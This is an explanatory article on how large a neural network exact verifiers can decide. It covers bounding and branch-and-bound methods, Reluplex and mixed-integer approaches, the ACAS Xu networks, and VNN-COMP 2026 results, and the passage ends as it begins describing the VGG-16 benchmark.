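# How large a neural network can be exactly verified, and how that limit has grown

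## What does it mean to decide a property of a neural network exactly?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about trained neural networks. Unlike a test, which shows what a network does on one input, a proof covers every input in a stated region. The demand for proofs comes mainly from uses where a rare wrong output can do serious harm, such as aircraft control. The persistent difficulty is size, because methods that can settle any question about a small network may run for days on a larger one. How large a network these methods can handle depends heavily on what counts as settling a question.

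### Networks and queries

A feed-forward neural network is a function arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers (the weights) and adds a second list (the biases). The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed during verification. Each value in a layer belongs to a neuron, and between layers each value passes through an activation function. The most common one in this field is ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear function, and checking it over a box of inputs would be trivial. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and verification is hard because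 there can be so many of them.

A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a property ψ of the outputs, and the task is to decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X for which the property fails (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Result tables therefore list a proved property as "unsat", because no counterexample can satisfy the constraints, and a violated one as "sat".

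Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. For an image that a classifier labels correctly, let X be the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, the perturbation radius. The property holds if the correct label has the highest score for every image in X. A proof covers only this small neighbourhood of one image and does not show that the classifier is robust around other images in the dataset.

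Many kinds of query can be reduced to finding the sign of a network output's minimum, which is often easier than finding the minimum itself. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) take the property that a weighted sum of the outputs exceeds a number b, and add a final layer that computes the weighted sum minus b. The property holds if the minimum of this new output over X is positive. If the minimum is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. Extra layers can encode "and" and "or" in the same way.

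The network and the query are normally in separate files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the current version of the field's standard query language, explains that they are kept separate so that a verifier can work directly on the model file that engineers deploy. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held yearly since 2020, adds a time limit. Its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), defines an instance as a property, a network and a timeout. A verifier has decided a query when it settles the answer as yes or no within that limit.

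### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". In the definitions of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, it is sound if every property it reports as true really is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. Neither quality is worth much alone: a program that always prints "true" is complete in this sense, and one that always prints "unknown" is sound. In ordinary usage, a complete verifier is a program that is sound and that, given enough time and memory, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier gives valid proofs but may stop at "unknown". (Older papers vary. Bunel and colleagues apply "unsound" to methods that can only refute properties.)

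A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and under competition conditions it often runs out. A timeout scores zero points, the same as an "unknown", while a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 and a wrong answer loses 150.

A counterexample is also easier for others to check than a proof, because they can simply run the network on it. In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers did this for submitted counterexamples in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if it met the specification with no numerical tolerance. The organisers do not yet check proofs, and describe machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. A false "proved" is therefore discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or if the benchmark's author knew the answer beforehand. Even when an algorithm is sound, the program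 that implements it can have bugs. On the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one strong tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

An exact answer applies directly to the mathematical function that verifiers analyse, and only indirectly to the running program. Verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. For example, Szász and colleagues note that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change the result. They built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Because these networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result is not evidence that ordinary networks misbehave in this way.

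### Bounding and splitting

Nearly all current complete verifiers alternate between two operations, the first of which is bounding. The verifier starts from the allowed input region and works layer by layer, computing a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value z that enters each neuron's ReLU. The limits are guaranteed to hold, though they may be wider than necessary. If l is at least zero, the neuron is active and its ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most zero, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero everywhere in the region. Both kinds are called stable, and they cause no difficulty because they behave linearly over the region. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU's kink at zero lies between them and the neuron is unstable. Stability depends on the query as well as the network, because a larger ε widens the ranges and makes more neurons unstable.

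Interval arithmetic is the bounding method that needs the least computation. It tracks only a lowest and highest value for each neuron and doesn't account for neurons sharing the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how this makes the bounds too wide, using two inputs between −1 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their total between −4 and 4. But the total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

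Linear bounds avoid part of this loss by keeping the input variables in the formula. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual bounds for an unstable neuron. The ReLU lies below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its end points, and above a line αz, where the verifier can use any slope α from 0 to 1. The gap between these lines and the ReLU is the relaxation error. Chaining the lines back through the layers gives a valid but possibly loose bound on the output in terms of the input.

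When the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits an unstable neuron, treating the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. In each case that neuron is linear, so its relaxation error disappears, and the verifier computes new bounds. It discards the cases it has proved and splits the others again. This method is called branch-and-bound, and Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of it. It is complete because the number of unstable neurons is finite. Once all of them have been split, each remaining case is a linear problem, which standard methods solve exactly. However, splitting s neurons can produce up to 2ˢ cases, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. Since the problem is NP-complete, nobody expects a method that is fast on every query.

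A verifier can also split the input region. This works well for networks with a few inputs but badly for those with thousands, so *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits on neurons instead.

Bounds of this sort can prove a property, but refuting it takes an actual input that violates it. Verifiers usually look for one with a quick gradient-based search before or during the splitting. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as closing in on the minimum from two sides. A guaranteed lower bound above zero proves the property, and any real input with a value below zero is a counterexample. Until the verifier finds one or the other, the answer is unknown.

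### A worked example

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The output y is the absolute value of x, but a verifier is not given this fact. The network is a one-input variant of the toy network that Bunel and colleagues use. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1] and the property to decide is that y is at most 1.5.

Both neurons receive values between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU's output between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is greater than 1.5, so it doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, because no input has been found that gives 2.

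Splitting on the sign of x gives two cases. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first is inactive and the second is active, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. In both cases y is below 1.5, which proves the property. Two neurons can require up to four cases, but here the sign of x determines the state of both, so two are enough.

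Linear bounds give the same result without a split. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Their sum is 1 because x cancels. Interval arithmetic allowed both neurons to reach 1 together, which is impossible for any single x. Linear bounds exclude this case because they are written as functions of x.

If the property is instead "y is at most 0.9", the linear bound is still 1, so an incomplete verifier relying on that bound alone would return "unknown". A complete verifier goes on to split and finds that y = x on the non-negative side, where the largest output is 1, at x = 1. This output breaks the property, so x = 1 is a counterexample.

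The amount of splitting therefore depends on both the query and how tight the bounds are. Tighter bounds take more computation, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* describes verifier design as a trade-off between bounding the whole problem carefully and bounding many small subproblems quickly but imprecisely.

### Measures of size

Papers report the size of a verification problem in several ways. The last column gives the values for the worked example.

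| Measure | What it counts | Depends on | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Weights and biases | Network | 7 (three of them zero biases) |
| ReLUs | Neurons with a ReLU activation | Network | 2 |
| Depth | Layers between input and output | Network | 1 hidden layer |
| Unstable ReLUs | ReLUs whose input can take either sign in the region | Network, region and bounding method | 2 for x in [−1, 1]; 0 for x in [0.5, 1] |
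| Effective input dimension | Input values that the query allows to vary | Region | 1 |

A network can be large by one of these measures and small by another. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Another family in the 2026 competition has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. For the image classifier VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, the effective input dimension depends on the query, because some queries let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 input values vary.

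Depth matters because looseness in the bounds compounds from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds inside a network with interval bounds, the output bounds of a four-layer digit classifier shifted by at most 5.64. On a six-layer classifier of the same width, the shift reached 792.

### Three meanings of "can verify a network"

Saying that a tool can verify a network of a given size may mean that the tool can load the network and compute bounds for it, that it has proved some queries about it, or that it can decide most of the queries people would want to ask about it. These are very different claims, and reports of record sizes do not always make clear which one is meant.

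Loading a network is mostly a question of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has over a billion weights. This took 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. The experiment measured only memory use, and bounds that fit in memory can still be far too loose to prove anything.

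Proving some queries about a network is an achievement, but its significance depends on the queries. Every network has easy ones. For example, a robustness query at a perturbation radius of zero only requires running the network once. Bound propagation proved one query on a large image classifier from the CIFAR-100 benchmark (photographs in 100 classes) without a single split. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGGNet16 queries, but those proofs do not establish how the network would behave on a random image at an arbitrary radius.

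A claim that a verifier decides most queries needs to state the set of queries, the time limit and the percentage decided. Konstantin Kaulen's contribution to the competition report comes close to this ideal. It covers six image classifiers trained to make their robustness easier to prove, with one query for each of 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, so it decided about 95%.

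Most benchmark percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on which queries were selected. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes queries that basic linear bounds could already prove. On the 200 that remained, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool without splitting, found 33 counterexamples and proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN decided 160. On a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple decided 149 of 150 queries. A high percentage also need not mean that the networks satisfy the properties being checked. α,β-CROWN decided 36 of 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers, all by finding counterexamples.

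## How large were the networks decided between 2010 and 2019?

In 2010, two researchers in Genoa proved a safety property of a neural network with three hidden neurons. By the end of the decade, an exact verifier had settled nearly all of 10,000 robustness queries about an image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. Almost all of this growth happened from 2017 onward, and the largest networks had been trained with proofs in mind.

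### A robot arm, two vehicles and a handwritten digit

Bunel and colleagues trace neural network verification back to a 2001 method for simple networks with one hidden layer. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) starts with a 2010 case study on an industrial robot arm. In that study, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella trained a network to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis from its six joint angles. The network has six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, for a total of 25 parameters. The property to verify was that no allowed combination of joint angles produces a prediction beyond a chosen distance from the centre.

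The hidden neurons use the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, so splitting cannot reduce the network to linear pieces. The researchers' tool, NeVer, covered the curve with boxes and passed the boxes to a constraint solver. If the solver found a violation, NeVer ran the real network on the input where it occurred. If the network's output stayed within the limit, the violation came from the boxes' imprecision, so NeVer made them smaller and tried again.

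All the positions in the training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. NeVer found real counterexamples for limits of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 metres, and proved a limit of 0.575 metres in about six seconds, which was 64% wider than the researchers wanted. Even for a network this small, a check that took 0.13 seconds with coarse boxes took almost 27 hours with boxes a hundred times finer. The method's place in a history of exact verification is debatable. Pulina and Tacchella call it complete, but Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, leave it out of their comparison because approximations of this kind can fail to settle a query.

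The limit had hardly moved by 2015. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) cites a study from that year in which a pendulum controller with 26 neurons was already a challenge. Ehlers's tool, Planet, handles networks made of linear pieces, with ReLUs and max-pooling neurons (which output the largest of their inputs). A logic solver chooses which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on and which input to each max-pooling neuron is largest, and a linear-programming solver checks whether any input to the network could produce those choices. Planet gives the linear-programming solver linear bounds on every neuron from the start, so it can often reject a combination of choices after only a few neurons are fixed.

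Ehlers tried Planet on two networks. One predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and has six inputs, 21 ReLUs and a max-pooling layer. Its 500 queries test how far the inputs can move before the prediction changes. When Bunel and colleagues reran them, Planet and most other solvers decided them all, in about ten seconds or less.

The other network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. It has 1,341 neurons and 9,344 connections, but only 18 ReLUs. It also has 48 max-pooling neurons with 16 inputs each, which brings the number of possible combinations to 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸, or 2²¹⁰. (The paper misprints this as 2¹⁶².) Planet decided five of Ehlers's seven queries about this network within four hours. For one image of a 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that the network never classifies it as a 4 when each pixel away from the border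 may change by up to 8%, but it ran out of time when the limit was 12%.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) put the previous limit for dedicated tools at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Its own test case had 300 neurons in six layers and came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had built it around a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Because memory is scarce in certified avionics, they trained 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, as a possible replacement for the table.

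Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score determines the advice. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and 13,305 parameters.

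Earlier solvers handled linear constraints well but split every ReLU into two cases, which for 300 ReLUs can mean 2³⁰⁰ separate linear problems. Reluplex delays these splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that starts from values that violate some linear constraints and repairs them step by step. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then adjusts one variable to fit the other and splits the ReLU only after five such repairs, which many ReLUs never reach. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest.

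Their illustration uses the two-neuron network from the worked example above, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, which breaks the requirement on y, so it raises y to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5, which fits its output of 0. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any ReLU into cases.

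In a test of eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each one in at most 93 seconds. Of the four general-purpose logic solvers tested, two answered two queries each and two answered none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within about a second and timed out on the others. According to its logs, it succeeded only when it did not have to split the problem into cases.

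The main experiment tested ten properties of the kind a certification authority might ask about. The times below are averages per network.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 2.7 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 8 minutes (proof), 39 minutes (refutations) |
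| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 11 minutes |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 5 minutes |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
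| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

In all, Reluplex decided 166 of 171 combinations of network and property, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, in about ten days of computing. The researchers were not worried by the 35 counterexamples to property 2, which they attributed to the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample to property 8 reflected a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain that network.

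The size of the input region explains some of the spread in times. Properties 3 and 4 confine the intruder to a narrow strip ahead of the aircraft, whereas property 7, whose check did not finish, allows every angle and almost the full range of distances and speeds. The effect is clearer in a separate test of local robustness on one network and five arbitrary inputs. For one of these inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness within radius 0.01 and 4 hours within radius 0.1.

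Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It monitors the accumulated error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that its proofs are sound. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on the method for convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

### Mixed-integer programming and 100,000 ReLUs

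Gurobi's poor showing against Reluplex owed a lot to how the researchers had described the problem to it. Gurobi solves mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables may take any value and others must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input z between l and u, and output y, fits this format with the help of one variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = z when a = 1. Katz and colleagues had used one very large constant in place of l and u. The constraints are still correct with such a constant, but they become very loose when the solver lets a take values between 0 and 1 to obtain bounds.

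Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed how much the description matters. They computed l and u for each neuron over only the small neighbourhood in the query. Computing these bounds over all possible images raised the average time on one classifier from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image. They used quick interval arithmetic first and slower linear programming only for neurons it left unstable. Stable neurons need no 0-or-1 variable. The verifier also drops any label it can prove will never get the highest score.

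The paper first appeared in late 2017, and a later version added larger networks that other researchers had published in 2018. Each query checks local robustness on a test image from MNIST or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with a limit of 1,200 seconds. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1. "Attacks" means training on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the network gets wrong. "LP" and "SDP" mean training to lower a provable upper bound on the worst-case error, computed with a linear or a semidefinite program respectively.

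| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Attacks | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 0% | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | SDP | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 16.45% | 312 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 0% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Attacks | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.00% | 136 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 0.01% | 46 s |
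| MNIST, large convolutional | LP | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 0.07% | 99 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | LP | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 0.36% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | LP | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 0.31% | 15 s |

The small convolutional network with LP training was the first MNIST classifier whose adversarial accuracy was computed exactly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. At ε = 0.1, the verifier found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none, so the adversarial accuracy was 95.62%. Before that, a strong attack had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the images, and the best proofs had shown only that the true share was at most 5.82%. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

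The verifier's speed was partly due to the Gurobi solver. With GLPK, the open-source solver that Planet and Reluplex used, it averaged 36 seconds per image on this network and timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### What the 100,000 figure means

The residual network, with 107,496 ReLUs, was far larger than any network a complete verifier had handled before, and the results showed that a high neuron count alone does not rule out an exact answer. But most of the queries were easy, because the network mislabels 72.93% of the test images without any changes, and each of those images is already a counterexample. The verifier had to analyze perturbations only for the remaining 2,707 of the 10,000 test images. The paper's percentages imply that it found counterexamples for 436 of these, proved 2,240 robust and left 31 undecided.

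On average, fewer than 2% of the network's ReLUs were unstable. The solver did no branching for at least half of the images, and it never examined more than 5,022 cases for a single image. Reluplex, which used looser bounds, made about 37,000 splits per network to prove property 1 on ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs.

The figure also does not carry over to networks with ordinary training, because every classifier in the table above was trained for robustness. The paper's only conventionally trained networks have 40 and 60 hidden ReLUs. Even among the robust networks, about one image in six remained undecided for the SDP-trained network with 500 ReLUs. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, that share dropped to 3%, with the same number of neurons and almost the same accuracy.

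### Branch-and-bound, and the first comparisons

At least four other groups published mixed-integer verifiers in 2017 and 2018, but according to Tjeng and colleagues none had released its code. This made it hard to tell which method performed best. Bunel and colleagues ran the first experimental comparison, giving each method one processor core and two hours per query. On 188 ACAS Xu queries, Reluplex decided 79.26%, while their own branch-and-bound method, BaBSB, decided 98.40% within one hour. BaBSB splits the input region, choosing the split that most improves a quick estimate of the bounds, and recomputes every neuron's bounds after each split. It takes about six times as long per case as Reluplex but has far fewer cases to examine. The comparison somewhat favours BaBSB, which used Gurobi for its linear programs while Reluplex and Planet used the slower GLPK.

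The table below sets the main results of the decade side by side.

| Year | Authors | Architecture | Size | Property | Time | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Pulina and Tacchella | One hidden layer, logistic | 25 parameters | Output stays within limits | 1–7 s | 6 of 6 |
| 2017 | Ehlers | Vehicle collisions, with max-pooling | 21 ReLUs | Robustness | About 10 s or less | 500 of 500 |
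| 2017 | Ehlers | MNIST, convolutional, with max-pooling | 18 ReLUs, 9,344 connections | Robustness and extreme scores | 2–33 min | 5 of 7 |
| 2017 | Katz and colleagues | ACAS Xu, fully connected | 300 ReLUs, 13,305 parameters | Ten safety properties | 5 min to 50 h (means) | 166 of 171 |
| 2017 | Bunel and colleagues | ACAS Xu, fully connected | 300 ReLUs, 13,305 parameters | Safety properties | Up to 1 h | 185 of 188 |
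| 2017–18 | Tjeng and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 ReLUs | Robustness, ε = 0.1 | 3.5 s (mean) | 100% |
| 2017–18 | Tjeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 ReLUs | Robustness, ε = 8/255 | 15 s (mean) | 99.69% |

Every method still failed on some small networks. Bunel and colleagues built 27 further queries by varying a digit network with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. Each query tests whether one output can exceed the other by a set amount, and no method decided more than half of them in two hours. Queries whose answer was close to changing were by far the hardest.

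In the extended 2019 version of their paper, Bunel and colleagues added a method for image networks that splits ReLUs instead of the input region. It estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound, using a single backward pass through the network for all of them. They tested it at radii from 0.14 to 0.175 on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and the same layout as the small convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues. Each linear program took more than two seconds, so they could solve fewer than 1,800 within the one-hour limit. To compare splitting strategies properly, they had to build a smaller copy with 1,226 ReLUs, on which a linear program took 0.17 seconds.

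## Which large networks have been decided since 2020?

In 2019, branch-and-bound was still slow on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. By 2026, the best verifier could decide most benchmark queries about photo classifiers with millions of parameters. Most of the comparable evidence from these years comes from one annual competition, so its rules largely determine what counts as "decided".

### How the competition works

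VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, and provide a script that generates the queries from a random seed. The teams that enter tools then vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, and any others with at least one vote form the extended track. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six with 245.

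Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query. The limits within a benchmark should total no more than six hours, which allows, for example, six queries of one hour each or 100 queries of 3.6 minutes. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The organisers adjust the limits to allow for the tools' startup times, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026.

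Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU). The other two have fewer processors and a single GPU, with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on the 24-gigabyte machine. A "timeout" therefore usually means that a tool failed to finish within minutes on one GPU. A longer run on better hardware might settle some of those queries.

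The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. As a result, a benchmark with 18 queries counts as much towards the final score as one with 1,080. Tools have received no bonus for speed since 2025.

Teams choose the settings for their own tools, and in 2025 they had to do so before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). But many benchmarks return year after year, so teams can prepare for them. The developers of one tool, NNV, say they tailor its approach to each benchmark, while those of NeuralSAT say theirs needs no tuning. The results show what experts can achieve on familiar kinds of problem, and someone with a new network might do worse.

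### The overall result in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The table shows the four that decided the most regular-track queries, along with SuperSimple, the minimal tool that never splits a query into cases.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Decided, of 3,373 | Incorrect or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
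| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the queries, but this figure mostly reflects small networks. Nearly a third of the queries come from one benchmark on sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 of them. The VGG-16, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, in which every network has more than two million parameters, contribute only 418 queries. Of these it decided 355, or 85%.

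It settled every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and most of the 209 queries it did not settle come from a few of the others. Of these, 77 involve vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and 63 involve the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers. Another 28 come from a benchmark with a deliberately short time limit, averaging 30 seconds per query, and 22 come from one that Kaulen built partly from queries that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle.

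For large networks, the number of proofs is a better measure of progress in verification methods than the number of decided queries, which also includes counterexamples. An ordinary gradient-based search is often enough to find a counterexample. SuperSimple found 1,007 this way, 85% of α,β-CROWN's total, but produced only 27% as many proofs.

Some of the 13 tools are not complete verifiers, and some produce proofs that are not fully reliable. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the observed range contains no violation, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound. NNV includes a method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees, and Ladner and colleagues do not say which benchmarks NNV used it on. The scoring counts such answers as proofs unless a valid counterexample contradicts them.

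α,β-CROWN gave only one wrong or unsupported answer, on SoundnessBench, where some queries are designed to have counterexamples that standard searches miss. It found 45 counterexamples there, against 39 for Vibecheck and 13 for NeuralSAT. This is a useful check because if one tool finds a hidden counterexample, any other tool's proof for the same query must be wrong.

In the extended track, α,β-CROWN gave an accepted answer to all 245 queries, with 91 proofs and 154 counterexamples. At least one of these answers is in doubt, because on a cruise-control network α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17 of the same 50. The rules allow such a conflict when a counterexample works only within a small numerical tolerance. In that case no tool loses points, and the organisers do not decide which answer is right.

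### The large networks

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks with large networks and two with complex architectures. It leaves out the two-level lattice (TLL) networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. "Varying inputs" is the effective input dimension. Time limits marked "about" are averages (a benchmark's total time divided by its number of queries).

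| Benchmark | Architecture | Parameters | Varying inputs | Time limit | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional, with max-pooling | 138M | One pixel to 150,528 values | About 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN | Convolutional, some with a vision transformer | 500k–68M | 5 | About 1,030 s | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| NN4Sys | Fully connected and convolutional | 33k–37M | 1–308 | About 110 s | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
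| MetaRoom | Convolutional | 466k–7.4M | 5,376 | About 210 s | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual | 3.6M | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Collins Aerospace | Convolutional, residual | 1.8M | 1.2M | About 3,600 s | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| YOLO | Convolutional, residual | No reliable figure | 8,112 | About 300 s | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
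| Vision transformers | Transformer | 68k–76k | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Most of the sizes come from an overview table that Ladner and colleagues have not fully updated. The table lists VGG-16, YOLO, the vision transformers and four other benchmarks in the extended track, but the organisers scored all seven in the regular track. The table's track labels are probably left over from 2025, because they add up to 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, the same split that Kaulen and colleagues give for that year.

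The overview's entry for YOLO is also wrong. It lists the figures for NN4Sys, up to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. The table above instead takes the input dimension from the image size, 52 × 52 pixels in three colours. The entry for TinyImageNet differs less from the benchmark's own description, which gives 64 × 64 images, while the overview's 9,408 inputs correspond to 56 × 56.

The Collins Aerospace network has the most inputs, 1.2 million, which is eight times as many as VGG-16, but a different network has the most parameters. All six answers about the Collins Aerospace network are counterexamples, and PyRAT, Vibecheck and a tool named n2v found all six as well. Among the networks in the table for which a tool has proved that a property holds, VGG-16 has the most parameters and the most inputs.

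### VGG-16

VGG-16 is a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2022, Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the VGG-16 benchmark to push verifiers towards larger networks. For each query, the verifier must determine whether changing some of a photograph's pixels could make the network misclassify it. A random seed determined which pixels may change.

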